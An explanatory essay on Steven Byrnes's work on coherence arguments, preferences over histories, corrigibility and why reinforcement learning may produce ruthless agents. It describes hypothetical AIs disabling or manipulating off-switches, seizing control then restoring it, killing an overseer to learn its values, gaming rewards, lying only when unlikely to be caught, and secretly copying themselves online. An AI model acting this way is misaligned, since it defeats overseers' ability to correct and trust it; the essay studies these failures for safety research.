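# Steven Byrnes on preferences over trajectories, corrigibility and ruthless AI agents

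## What coherence arguments require of an agent

Steven Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who studies how people might control a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to learn and plan across as wide a range of tasks as humans can. Byrnes (2021) argued in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* that such an AI could care about how events unfold as well as how the world ends up, and that an AI with both concerns might pursue ambitious goals and still let people switch it off. The coherence arguments of decision theory bear mainly on whether such an agent is possible, and less on whether it would stay that way or whether anyone knows how to build it.

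In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it expects them to lead to. A utility function assigns a number to each thing that might happen. An agent maximizes expected utility when it weights each number by how likely that thing is to happen if it takes a given action, and then takes the action with the highest total. In reinforcement learning, programmers let a program try actions, give what happens a numerical reward, and adjust the program so that high-scoring actions become more likely.

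Very different goals tend to call for the same means, which is known as instrumental convergence. *Shutdown problem*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to bring someone coffee. The AI has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it cannot bring the coffee once it is off.

Corrigibility is the property that would counteract this. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the notion for an AI that cooperates when its makers try to correct it. Byrnes uses the word narrowly, for an AI that lets people shut it down or change its goals, and sets aside a stronger and vaguer sense associated with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Even the narrow sense contains several requirements:

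- The AI does not resist shutdown or disable its off-switch.
- It repairs the switch if the switch breaks.
- It does not press the switch itself.
- It does not persuade or manipulate anyone into pressing it.

An AI can meet some of these requirements and fail others. One that does not mind being shut down may also not mind if its shutdown switch is broken, and one that values shutdown too highly may try to cause it. Soares and colleagues also ask that any new agents the AI builds be corrigible.

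### The pizza cycle

Coherence arguments are the usual reason for modeling a capable AI as a maximizer of expected utility. They are meant to show that an agent will do worse by its own standards if it does not act as if it had a utility function. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presented them in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), beginning with the example of a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion.

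No three numbers can represent those tastes, since each would have to be larger than the next all the way round the circle. The diner also loses money. Holding a slice of mushroom, the diner pays a cent to swap it for pineapple, then swaps for free to onion and back to mushroom, ending up one cent poorer with the original slice. If every swap costs a cent, as in Byrnes's retelling, 100 rounds of three swaps cost $3 and leave the diner with the same pizza. Philosophers call someone in this position a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, a candidate for a professorship pays a dean $20 for each change of contract and is $60 poorer after returning to the first one.

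Yudkowsky calls the diner's strategy dominated, meaning that some other strategy, in this case refusing every trade, does strictly better. Any of the six consistent rankings of three toppings would also prevent the loss, so the argument does not show which pizza is best.

The same reasoning applies to quantities. In Yudkowsky's example, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange, trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then sells one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. Alice ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than at the start. To rule out losses like this, a trader has to act as if apples and oranges had a consistent relative price, and a full set of such prices amounts to a utility function. Yudkowsky then argues similarly that, in gambles, the weights an agent puts on uncertain outcomes have to behave like probabilities.

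A later critique, *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that the theorems people cite for this conclusion do not exist. Byrnes's objection is milder. He accepts the reasoning but asks what the diner wanted in the first place.

Suppose the customer has no interest in pizza and enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen. The purchases are the same, but $3 has now bought 300 trips, which may be cheap entertainment for this customer. The conclusion that the purchases were self-defeating depended on an unstated premise that the customer's preferences were about which pizza they ended up with.

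### Final states and whole histories

The difference is easy to write down. Let a history of the world be h = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₙ), where each s is a state of the world and each a is an action. Consequentialist preferences, in Byrnes's usage, have the form

U(h) = u(sₙ),

where sₙ is the state after the course of action is finished, and in the central cases long after. Two histories that end in the same state get the same score, whatever happened on the way. A utility function over whole histories, U(h), has no such restriction. The ordinary diner scores sₙ by the pizza and the money left at the end, and on that measure the circle of trades is a pure loss. The other customer scores h by the number of trips the waiter makes, minus the money spent, and comes out ahead if each trip is worth more than a cent.

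Byrnes originally called all preferences outside the restricted form "preferences over trajectories". One commenter objected that a trajectory is a consequence of what the agent does, so preferences over trajectories would be the purest form of consequentialism. Byrnes had meant the phrase to be as broad as possible, covering even a rule such as "do not turn left at this moment". He replaced it in the post with "other kinds of preferences".

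Another commenter doubted that preferences about future states could be separated from preferences about history, because states contain records. If a logbook lists every event as it happens, a preference about the past can be expressed as a preference about what the book will contain at the end. Byrnes answered with two extreme cases. If the agent can tamper with the book, it will, which is typical of an agent pursuing a future state. If nobody can tamper with the book, the agent in effect cares about the history, and the book is just the means its designers used to make it care. The formal distinction therefore depends somewhat on how the agent's preferences are described, but what matters for safety is whether the agent behaves as if it were bent on a distant outcome.

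### Any behavior can be optimal

In 2018 Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, showed how little coherence demands once utility may depend on the whole history. Take any policy π, that is, any rule that specifies an action for every situation the agent might reach. Score a complete history 1 if every action in it is the one π prescribes, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows π is certain to score 1, whatever the world does in response, and no history scores higher. So π maximizes expected utility. Since π could have been any policy at all, every behavior is optimal under some utility function, including a robot that only twitches and a diner who trades pizzas in a circle forever. (Shah's own version awards a point at each step. The all-or-nothing score avoids a loophole in which an agent departs from π once in order to keep the game going and collect more points.)

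Coherence alone therefore does not require an agent to be a pure consequentialist. An AI that gives up some of its final goal because of what would happen along the way is not necessarily making a mistake by its own standards, and an outside observer could not prove a mistake from its behavior alone.

However, the result gives no reassurance about what AIs will want. Because every possible behavior satisfies the condition, it cannot predict how an AI will behave, and it is as compatible with a ruthless AI as with a corrigible one. Any conclusion about an AI's goals therefore needs a further assumption about those goals. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, johnswentworth (2024) explicitly assumes values over the state of the world at a final time.

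Some existing arguments might supply that premise. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* accepts that any behavior fits some utility function but holds that coherence still pushes agents toward pursuing goals. Yudkowsky has replied to Shah that if developers grade an AI on later outcomes, strategies that run in circles get low grades, so training would remove an unusual preference for circular trades. That seems right, but it is a claim about how people train AIs and has to be judged on evidence about training. Byrnes largely shares Yudkowsky's expectation. A note added to the 2021 post cites "very good reasons" to expect powerful AGIs to act on preferences about the distant future, and in later work he argues that reinforcement learning makes agents ruthless by default.

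### Why the off-switch looked hard

Soares and colleagues reduced the problem to three steps. The agent takes an action a₁, observes o, which includes whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and takes a final action a₂. The programmers have a normal utility function N, their possibly flawed first attempt to state what they want, and a utility function S that rewards shutting down. They need to combine the two so that the agent shuts down when they press the button, has no incentive to prevent or cause the press, builds only successors that also obey, and otherwise maximizes N.

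The obvious combination is to use N if nobody presses the button and S if somebody does. If normal operation is worth 10, shutdown is worth 0, and the chance of a press is one half, leaving the button alone is worth 5 on average. Disabling it guarantees normal operation but loses 1, which leaves 9, so the agent disables it. If shutdown is worth 20 instead, the agent does best by getting the programmers to press the button, and Soares and colleagues point out that it might deliberately do harm to provoke them. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, defends giving an AI the goal of being shut down and argues that the incentive to manipulate people is a less serious problem than it appears.

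The natural repair is to make both cases worth the same. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, watching an AI for signs of defection. If the AI expects exactly as much utility when the explosives go off as when they do not, it has no reason to seize the detonator. In the variant that Soares and colleagues analyzed, the agent receives N if nobody presses the button and S + f(a₁) if somebody does, where

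f(a₁) = E(N | not pressed; a₁) − E(S | pressed; a₁)

and E stands for the expected value given the first action. The correction removes what the agent expects from S and puts in what it would have expected from N. Either way the first action is worth E(N | not pressed; a₁), and the agent chooses it as though nobody were ever going to press the button.

That is also why the agent would not repair a broken switch. A working switch matters only if somebody presses it, and in that case the correction cancels any difference it makes. If the repair would reduce N even slightly, the agent skips it, however low S scores an AI that cannot shut down. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site and would not accept any inconvenience to make the machines halt on command. They add that Armstrong's own version avoids this failure but leads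 the agent to act as if it had false beliefs, and so to take bad gambles.

Their variant also has a stranger defect. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent 10 for heads and nothing for tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent values this plan at 10 and builds the arm. Soares and colleagues concluded that no solution yet existed. In 2021 Byrnes still described the problem as open, although one commenter who had published on indifference methods considered it largely closed.

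Another approach was to leave the AI unsure of its own goal, so that it would defer to people who know better. Yudkowsky's objection is known as the problem of fully updated deference. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* gives an example in which an AI thinks that its true utility function is U₁, U₂ or U₃, and that humans act on the correct one. When its programmers reach for the off-switch while it is pursuing U₁, it concludes that U₁ is wrong. A compromise between U₂ and U₃ would score 4 out of 10 under either, while people left to themselves would score 6 under whichever is correct, so the AI prefers shutdown to the compromise. But it could score close to 10 by staying on, studying people until it knows which function is correct, and then pursuing that one. In Byrnes's version, the AI kills its overseer and takes the brain apart to learn the overseer's preferences.

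Making human behavior uninformative does not help, because the AI had a reason to defer only if human behavior tracks the right answer. The objection matters most if the AI would learn the wrong values, since people would have much less need of an off-switch if it were sure to learn the right ones. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the argument as MIRI's reply to Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley. Carey (2017) found in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that such value-learning systems can also lose their incentive to follow shutdown commands if programmers specify the possible reward functions incorrectly.

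### What the earlier work had assumed

Byrnes took this record as a sign that researchers had been using the wrong kind of preference. The original post described the work of the 2010s as a search for a utility function over future states. But whether people can turn an AI off whenever they like depends on the whole course of events, and a ranking of final states seems a poor way to express that.

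A commenter pointed out that this was inaccurate. Armstrong's utility function applies to entire possible worlds, which the method groups by their history up to the critical event. Soares and colleagues' function, U(a₁, o, a₂), covers everything that happens in their three-step scenario. Another paper, on AIs that people can safely interrupt, assigns a reward at every time step. The commenter suggested that preferences over future states were a simplification from thought experiments and had never limited the research. Byrnes conceded the point, admitted not having read the indifference paper, and updated the post to note that the method's utility function is not over future states.

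The correction weakens the diagnosis because researchers already had utility functions over histories and still could not meet all their own requirements. Allowing such functions is therefore not enough. Shah's construction guarantees that for any corrigible policy, some score over histories makes it optimal, but writing down that score requires already having the policy. Simple attempts to write one directly go wrong. In the comments, Byrnes offered a ranking that put "nobody presses the switch" first, "someone presses the switch and the AI turns off" second, and "someone presses the switch and the AI stays on" last. A commenter objected that an AI with those preferences would have a reason to control whether anyone presses the switch. People want the AI to turn off if they press it, which depends on cause and effect, including in cases that may never occur. Byrnes explained that he meant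 the ranking to describe what a person wants, and agreed that the concept to give an AI would involve causality and counterfactuals.

Byrnes still objected that Yudkowsky and Soares seemed, in their writings, to expect powerful AGIs to be pure long-term consequentialists. Byrnes thought they were right about how formidable such an AI would be, but had not considered that an AI could be only partly consequentialist and only modestly less powerful. Such an AI might, for example, want paperclips and also want humans to remain in control.

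## The 2021 proposal and whether mixed preferences would last

*Consequentialism & corrigibility* sketches such an AI, a corrigible paperclip maximizer. The AI thinks of possible plans, each a whole course of action extended over time. For each plan:

1. It judges how well the plan fits the concept "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe".
2. It judges how well the plan fits the concept "the humans will remain in control".
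3. It combines the two scores, perhaps as a weighted average.

The AI then carries out a plan that scores well on both concepts. Byrnes expects the AI to learn these concepts, which are not formulas, much as people learn the idea of going to a football game. That idea combines what someone does now, what happens at the game and what comes afterwards.

Some invented numbers, not Byrnes's, illustrate how this might work. Each plan gets a score from 0 to 1 on each concept, and the concepts have equal weight. The last two columns replace "remain in control" with "ultimately wind up in control".

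| Plan | Paperclips | Humans remain in control | Average | Humans ultimately wind up in control | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run an honest factory | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.725 | 0.95 | 0.725 |
| Disable the off-switch | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.05 | 0.475 |
| Disempower people, then restore them | 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.9 | 0.875 |

Running an honest factory is easily the best plan for an AI that wants humans to "remain" in control. If it instead wants humans to "ultimately wind up" in control, it does best by taking over, making its paperclips and handing power back much later.

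One can write the difference using a function c(s) that measures how much control people have in state s. "Ultimately wind up" depends on c(sₙ), the value at the end. "Remain" depends on the lowest value of c(sₜ) at any time t, which no later recovery can raise. Years later, a commenter on the proposal thought that "remain" still expressed a preference about future states, just about all of them. Byrnes agrees that a preference can cover several dates and still be consequentialist, for instance if it concerns the world in both 3000 and 4000. He cares about whether what happens during the plan plays a big part in the decision.

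### Combining the two scores

The honest factory wins in the table partly because the weights are equal. If control had less than about 31% of the total weight, the AI would disable the switch.

A more serious problem arises if the paperclip score has no upper limit. Suppose it is the number of paperclips in billions, while control still runs from 0 to 1. An honest factory that scores 0.95 on control and makes 1 billion paperclips averages 0.975, while a takeover that scores 0.05 on control and makes 1,000 billion averages about 500. Even if control gets 99% of the weight, a takeover still wins if it makes 99 billion more paperclips than the factory. Multiplying the scores does not solve the problem either, because the takeover then wins if it makes more than 19 times as many paperclips as the factory.

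The designers could cap the paperclip score, or have the AI reject any plan that falls below some minimum level of control. Byrnes did not choose a rule. The later commenter asked him whether an AI that gives control enough weight to be safe would still be useful, and whether it might favor plans that make people less likely to press the switch, through steps that each look harmless. In the example above, a fourth plan might have the AI make itself so convenient that people rarely question it. If that plan scored 0.8 on both concepts, it would beat the honest factory and pass a minimum of 0.75. The AI's concept of control therefore has to register small losses as well as outright takeovers.

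### Byrnes's own answers to objections

In the 2021 post, Byrnes considers what happens when the AI meets situations unlike any it has learned from. The AI might notice that the associations making up a concept no longer fit together, as a person might in a very strange case. It could then rate the plan lower or ask a human. Byrnes calls this "a very important and hard and open question" and says he has not answered it, though he knows of no argument that the approach is doomed. He is also unsure that "the humans remain in control" is the right concept. The AI might need several concepts, such as "I'm being helpful" or "I'm behaving in a way that my programmers intended".

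Byrnes is more confident about self-modification. If an AI planned to remove its own concern for human control, or to build a successor without it, the plan would score badly because it would leave humans without control, so the AI would reject it. He calls this answer incomplete too, because the AI might do either thing by accident, without ever considering it as a plan.

Byrnes argues that such an AI could still compete, because it could invent things, debug its own code and carry out long-term plans without human help. People have mixed preferences too, and they invented rocket engines. He worries, though, that making the details reliable might require extra precautions, such as frequent human approval, that would slow the AI down. He also rejects building AIs with no preferences about the future. He thinks they would be too weak to do original safety research or invent powerful technologies,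 and that sooner or later somebody else would build a dangerous consequentialist AI.

The human comparison is reasonable evidence that an agent can have mixed preferences and still be quite capable. It is weaker evidence about an AI that can rewrite itself, since humans cannot do that.

### Control depends on what would have happened

People control an AI if it would turn off when they pressed the switch, even if they never press it. One commenter on the 2021 post saw this as the main gap in the proposal and expressed it formally. Let π be a policy, d(π) the history that follows when developers deploy it, and u(π) the score of the policy. The commenter calls u consequentialist if, for some function v that scores histories,

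u(π) = v(d(π)).

Under this definition, the policy matters only through what it leads to. It is broader than Byrnes's definition and includes the preference of the restaurant customer who enjoys making the waiter run back and forth. It excludes a preference that one particular weight in a neural network be as high as possible, because that preference is about the policy itself.

Corrigibility does not seem to fit the formula. Two AIs could run identical factories for a year in which nobody touches the off switch. One would have shut down on request and the other would have refused. Their histories are the same, so v gives them the same score, even though people were in control of only the first.

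Rewarding the AI for shutting down when the button is pressed and for staying on when it isn't would not fix this, because the AI can also earn the reward by making sure nobody presses the button. The ranking Byrnes offered in the thread had the same problem.

Byrnes then suggested scoring each history from the outside, based on everything in it, including the AI's thoughts and whether it was trying to manipulate anyone. The commenter suspected a circularity. Suppose the best history is one in which the AI plays tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move. An AI that searches many strategies and settles on tit-for-tat is running a different program from one that simply plays it, so it cannot produce exactly that history. Byrnes answered that the concept he actually had in mind would involve self-reference, causality and counterfactuals.

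His design has some room for this because the AI scores plans before acting, and a plan can include what the AI would do if someone reached for the switch. The criticism therefore does not rule out the design, though it does show that "the humans will remain in control" is a much more complicated concept than it sounds.

The same commenter cited a finding by the AI researcher Alex Turner that preferences over trajectories would lead to even more power-seeking than preferences over states. Most possible rankings of histories still give great weight to the distant future. Byrnes replied that he meant "preferences over trajectories" more broadly than the commenter did. On either meaning, such preferences make an AI safer only if they are the right ones.

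### Learned concepts and the demand for mathematics

In the exchange about a logbook that records the past, Byrnes granted a stronger version of the objection. The laws of physics are reversible, so in principle the exact state of the world at midnight on January 1, 2050 determines everything that happened before it. Any ranking of histories up to that moment could be rewritten as a ranking of final states. But a wish to tell the truth now would become an impossibly complicated preference about the positions of atoms in 2050. Byrnes concluded that a utility function over final states could in theory produce corrigible behavior, but that there may be none anyone could realistically define.

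The commenter who had raised the logbook thought the main difficulty was that if the AI has a component that recognizes corrigible plans, the part that searches for effective plans will also search for ways to fool that component. Programmers can keep a chess program from making illegal moves because they can list the legal moves, but nobody can make such a list of corrigible plans.

Byrnes answered with the example of Sally, who wants to save the rainforest. She judges each plan by her own concept of saving it and her understanding of what the plan would do, so she would refuse a machine that would just make her believe she had saved it. Byrnes wants an AI to care about human control in the same way, and to want to keep caring about it.

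He admitted that this leaves another problem. Sally and her colleague Ahmed both want to save the rainforest, but they might disagree about whether moving every tree and animal to another planet, or replacing the forest with a simulation of every atom, would count as saving it. Sally could then sincerely pursue their shared goal by doing something Ahmed strongly opposes. An AI could likewise disagree with its makers about what counts as human control, and a powerful AI would have many more opportunities to act on the difference. The reply explains why an AI need not want to deceive itself, but it doesn't ensure that the AI's concept of human control matches ours.

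The later commenter found this too abstract. The commenter said that researchers at MIRI had worked on the problem longer and more concretely without success, and that Byrnes should write "the human remains in control" as a utility function in a simple toy world. The commenter argued that good abstract concepts usually have a simple mathematical core, and that writing it down would expose conflicts that are hard to see in a verbal description. As an example, the commenter cited Max Harms's attempt to formalize corrigibility in terms of human empowerment. An AI with an inconsistent concept of helpfulness might trade away its helpfulness piece by piece, as the pizza diner does with money, until it acted only on its other goal.

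Byrnes replied that nobody knows how to formalize fuzzy concepts that extend over time, though human brains clearly use them. He said he would not publish a formalization if he had one, because it might help people build dangerous AI. He also said the commenter had mistaken the purpose of the post, which was to rebut the claim that this line of research is fundamentally doomed, and that he did not have a plan he knew would work. Someone can refute an argument that a strategy will never prove a theorem without being able to prove the theorem that way.

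That is a fair defense of a limited claim, but it also means the sketch offers little evidence that anyone can build such an AI. Byrnes said in the exchange that he had become somewhat more skeptical of the research direction over the previous two years.

### Preferences between trajectories of the same length

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has a more formal proposal. In Thornley's design, the length of a trajectory is the time until the AI shuts down, and the AI has preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Suppose trajectories A and A+ both end in shutdown after a year, but A+ has more paperclips, and trajectory B lasts two years. The AI prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them.

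This differs from indifference. An agent that valued A and B exactly equally, and preferred A+ to A, would have to prefer A+ to B as well. Thornley's agent has no preference between A+ and B, so no single utility function can represent its preferences. That seems to expose it to a money pump, since it could swap A+ for B and then B for A. Thornley answers that the agent should never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down, so it would refuse the last swap.

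For gambles, the design adds a rule that the AI never chooses an option that is worse for some shutdown time and better for none. Suppose that disabling the switch would leave the AI with slightly fewer paperclips for any given shutdown time. The AI has no preference for a later shutdown that could make up for the loss, so it doesn't disable the switch.

Thornley's design needs only the fairly simple notion of how long the AI runs, while Byrnes's needs a rich concept of human control. But under Thornley's design, by the same reasoning, the AI would not repair a broken switch if doing so meant making fewer paperclips and brought no other benefit. In Byrnes's sketch, the broken switch would lower the control score, so the AI would have a reason to fix it.

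### Whether consequentialist preferences would win out

Even if developers gave an AI both kinds of preference, the consequentialist ones might come to dominate. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), which is mostly about why controlling future AI will be hard, lists this question among Byrnes's disagreements with Yudkowsky. If a superintelligence can remain an impure consequentialist, keeping both kinds of preference, more good outcomes become possible. For example, it might gain power and hand it to some person or institution, or arrange a long period of human reflection and accept whatever people decided, so its makers would not have to get its own vision of the future exactly right.

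According to the external competition argument, an AI that cares only about the distant future should outcompete one with scruples, because it can use any means that works. Byrnes had already accepted much of this in 2021, agreeing that an AI that cares purely about paperclips will make more of them than one that also cares about human control. But any AI that cares about people has this kind of disadvantage, whether or not that preference is consequentialist. An AI whose goal is human flourishing, for example, cannot remove the oxygen from the atmosphere to stop its tiny factories from rusting.

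Byrnes regards this as mostly a feature of the strategic situation and outside technical safety research, but it still has to be dealt with. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that even a well-designed AI would have to help with the problem that some other group will sooner or later build a misaligned one. Byrnes tentatively thinks that "pivotal acts", drastic steps to prevent this, may be less bad than any other plan. So the external argument gives a reason to doubt that AIs with mixed preferences would stay in charge of the world, but no reason to think that any one of them would lose its scruples.

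According to the internal competition argument, an AI's consequentialist preferences would gradually displace the rest as it reflects on what it wants. Whether this happens depends largely on how the AI combines its preferences. If it uses one utility function in some situations and a second in others, it has a reason, while the first is active, to rewrite its code so that the first always applies. The later commenter used this to argue that an AI's preferences must form a single consistent whole. The 2021 sketch avoids this particular problem because the AI scores every plan, including plans to change itself, on both concepts.

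Byrnes generally answers the internal argument by saying that an AI with a non-consequentialist preference would use its intelligence to serve that preference too. Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher who had commented on drafts of the essay, thought this missed the point, because someone who sincerely wants to respect a constraint and also achieve other goals will look for plans that do both. These plans may look like loopholes to an outsider, but the agent sees them as "clever ways to achieve all goals". Gillen compares a pure constraint to disgust at picking up insects. Someone with that disgust may be happy to have somebody else pick them up, and might choose to lose the disgust if it got in the way of something important. Gillen suggests that people's refusal to murder seems sturdier because they also have consequentialist preferences for preventing suffering and death.

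The same difficulty applies to successors. An AI that wants more people to live will build successors that want this too, but an AI that only objects to committing murder itself has no such reason to pass on its objection. Gillen says preferences like this objection need extra machinery to survive.

Byrnes replied that the important difference is whether a preference refers to the agent that has it. "I want this person to retain power continuously" is about the world, so an AI with that goal would want its successors to share it. The goal also applies at every moment, not just in the distant future. An AI that wanted the person to have power eventually might lock them up somewhere safe while it gathered power for them, but one that wanted them to keep power throughout would have to leave them in charge. Gillen agreed that such goals would carry over to successors.

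Byrnes was less sure about goals such as "I want to be a good friend". Someone who builds a robot to murder a friend has not killed the friend directly but has still been a bad friend, so perhaps a sense of responsibility extends to the things an agent creates. He accepted that this might allow loopholes or fail under closer philosophical examination. The doubt applies less to the 2021 proposal's "The humans will remain in control", which is about the world and should pass to successors, than to the alternatives he suggested, such as "I'm being helpful", which are about the AI's own conduct.

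Nate Soares's *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) describes another way a constraint could fail. In its story, developers train an AI to avoid deceptive thoughts, although deceiving them would still help it with its task. The AI restates its problem in an abstract form where nothing looks like deception, solves it, and translates the answer back into a plan that misleads the developers. An AI that cared about honesty as Sally cares about the rainforest would reject the plan once it understood the effect. But it would have to check the plan's effect on people's beliefs before acting, and Byrnes's answer on self-modification had left open what an AI might do without thinking. A related worry, raised in 2026, is that an AI's norms could drift without the AI ever deciding to abandon them.

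### Whether Byrnes misreads Yudkowsky

Gillen also objected that Byrnes was arguing against a position Yudkowsky does not hold. None of the passages Byrnes had linked to says that a superintelligence would have preferences only about future outcomes. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* usually makes clear what the agent in each example wants, and explicitly allows a person to value the feeling of certainty while making a decision. Yudkowsky warns there that this feeling probably should not outweigh millions of dollars or human lives. The later commenter agreed with Gillen and thought Yudkowsky has always meant preferences over whole worlds, including their histories.

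Byrnes pointed to the problem of fully updated deference, which he thinks makes little sense unless the AI's preferences are purely about the future. He also cited Yudkowsky's description of a paperclip maximizer as a kind of malfunctioning time machine that outputs whatever will lead to more paperclips. He guessed, with low confidence, that Yudkowsky would answer any direct question about utility functions correctly but had not applied the answer to the rest of his thinking about AI risk. In case he had misread Yudkowsky, Byrnes changed the essay to ask why "someone" might expect pure consequentialism.

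Gillen also expects advanced AIs to be impure consequentialists, so the dispute matters less for the proposal than it might seem. The later commenter, too, saw nothing wrong in principle with an AI that cares about more than the far future. But he or she thought a utility function with the properties Byrnes wants would be very complex, so an AI would be unlikely to learn it. Byrnes agreed that he had not written one down and might get stuck if he tried. He worries more about a third argument for pure consequentialism, that training selects for it, than about either kind of competition.

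## Why Byrnes expects reinforcement learning to produce ruthless agents

The training argument is that training favors models that score highly, and a model that cared only about its score would score highest. As training methods improve, real models should become more like it. Byrnes calls this argument and the two competition arguments "directionally valid". In *Foom & Doom 2* he adds that the training argument's strength depends on the details of the training, and that for the kind of AI he expects, it points to "something real and scary".

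He calls that kind of AI "brain-like AGI", meaning an AI that learns and plans by the same principles as the human brain. Nobody has built one. Byrnes classes it as actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning, and thinks that for safety purposes it would have more in common with MuZero, a program that learned to play board games and video games, than with today's chatbots.

### How such an agent learns

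The AI has a part that chooses actions (the actor) and a part that judges them (the critic). It repeats a loop:

1. A planner comes up with possible plans.
2. A world model, learned from experience, predicts what each plan would lead to.
3. The critic, or value function, estimates how good that would be, and the AI carries out the plan with the best estimate.
4. The reward function, a piece of code that the programmers wrote, scores what actually happens.
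5. The learning algorithm adjusts the value function to bring its estimates closer to the rewards that arrive.

A standard rule for the last step is temporal-difference learning:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Here V(s) is the estimated value of situation s, r is the reward the AI has just received, and s′ is the situation it is in now. γ sets how much weight later rewards get, and α sets how fast the AI learns. Suppose the AI values a situation at 2, receives a reward of 10, and expects no further reward. If α is 0.1, the estimate rises to 2.8, and with repetition it approaches 10.

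In this formula, the programmers' intentions affect the AI only through the code that produces r. The AI chooses its plans using V, its own estimate, and receives the reward only after it has acted.

### Competence needs an explanation

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, Byrnes imagines an AI that can run an innovative company for years or invent a new scientific paradigm. Random actions would practically never achieve this, and he thinks only two explanations of how the AI finds the right actions work in practice. One is consequentialism, where the AI wants certain things to happen and searches for actions that bring them about. The other is imitation, where it predicts what a skilled human would do and does the same.

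Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms belong to the first group. A search ranks plans by their score, so if the score leaves out whether anyone gets hurt, a plan isn't penalized for harming people. Byrnes calls such algorithms "ruthless-ifiers". With a strong enough search, "it's good if the human is happy" becomes a goal of making the human's happiness as probable as possible, and forcibly drugging the human would be a very effective way to do that.

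Byrnes argues by elimination but does not rule out a third explanation. His step from search to ruthlessness also depends on his claim that nobody knows how to write a reward function that would make an AI care about people. An agent that searches for high-scoring plans is ruthless only about things the score omits. The corrigible paperclip maximizer of 2021 searches this way too, but it leaves its off-switch alone because one of its two scores is for human control.

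### Wrong rewards and wrong estimates

Byrnes also appeals to the experience of people who worked with these algorithms before chatbots took over the field. Lehman and colleagues (2018) described a student who used an evolutionary algorithm to create a program for a version of tic-tac-toe in which the board has no edges and a player needs five marks in a line to win. The algorithm, which repeatedly varies the programs that score best, produced a player that requested moves very far away on the board. Opposing programs crashed when they tried to process these moves, so the player won by default.

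This is specification gaming, because the score rewarded something its author did not want. The method was not reinforcement learning, but it selected for a high score in the same way.

Goal misgeneralization is a fault in the value function, which can assign the wrong value to a plan unlike anything the AI has tried. Suppose the reward function includes a penalty for breaking into other computers, but the AI has never broken into one. It has never received the penalty, so the penalty has had no effect on what it wants. An AI that understood its own code might delete the penalty before receiving it.

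Byrnes thinks people often exaggerate this second problem, because a brain-like AGI would keep learning. Once it tried something new, the reward would correct its estimate. He makes exceptions for actions that nobody can undo, such as rewriting the reward function or releasing a copy of the AI, and for experiences the AI deliberately avoids, as a person might refuse an addictive drug so as not to start wanting it. In these cases, even a perfect reward function could take effect too late.

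So far, programmers have dealt with both problems by noticing bad behavior and changing the code. The tic-tac-toe player could do nothing about that, but an AI that plans well could foresee the correction and hide whatever would prompt it.

### Learning not to get caught

*“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) applies this reasoning to lying. Byrnes calls a reward function behaviorist if it depends only on outward behavior and the state of the world, not on what the AI is thinking. Nearly all reward functions in the literature are behaviorist, including game scores and ratings by human judges.

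A behaviorist reward can punish only the lies that are detected. If a lie gains the AI g, the penalty when it is caught is L, and the chance of detection is p, then lying is worth g − pL on average. With invented values of g = 2 and L = 10, a lie that supervisors catch 90% of the time is worth −7, while a lie they can hardly check and catch 5% of the time is worth +1.5. The learning algorithm pushes the value function toward accurate predictions of reward, and "it's bad to get caught lying" predicts these rewards better than "it's bad to lie".

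The more complicated rule is not too hard to learn. Byrnes points out that a program like MuZero can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue. He expects the habit of undetected rule-breaking to spread until the AI would secretly copy itself onto the internet if it had a safe opportunity. The copy could gather money and computing power, which would help with almost any goal the original had.

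Developers might set traps, offering the AI fake chances to misbehave and punishing it when it takes them. Byrnes compares such an AI to a prisoner whom guards have caught and punished after several escape attempts. If a riot left the guards dead and the front door open, the prisoner would leave. The punishments have taught the prisoner which attempts fail, but the prisoner still wants to be free.

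Better monitoring, perhaps with the help of other AIs, would raise p, but probably not to 1 for every kind of lie. Byrnes had also argued that small evasions shade into serious ones, though after criticism he conceded that this step is not decisive. The argument that a behaviorist reward gives honesty and undetected lying the same score seems strong. It is less clear what an AI would learn if its lies almost never succeeded, because Byrnes's argument depends on the AI discovering for itself that sneaky behavior is rewarded.

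Byrnes therefore accepts the training argument only in part. He thinks it applies to behaviorist rewards, which are the default, but may fail for non-behaviorist rewards, which depend partly on the AI's thoughts, as he believes human social drives do. Not every non-behaviorist reward helps, however, and he thinks a reward for curiosity makes the problem harder.

### Agents that do not pursue reward

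Some researchers object that trained agents do not literally try to maximize their reward. Byrnes agrees that a learning algorithm with reward function X need not produce a model that wants X, even if the model fully understands X and its own training. Evolution similarly selected humans for passing on their genes, but most people who know this still want other things.

He replies that an agent is ruthless if it has no intrinsic concern for whether people live or die. An AI can lack that concern even if it makes mistakes, has inconsistent preferences and wants something other than its reward. An AI that wanted a mixture of paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be just as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips. Not being a pure consequentialist doesn't make an agent kind either, as the restaurant customer's treatment of the waiter shows.

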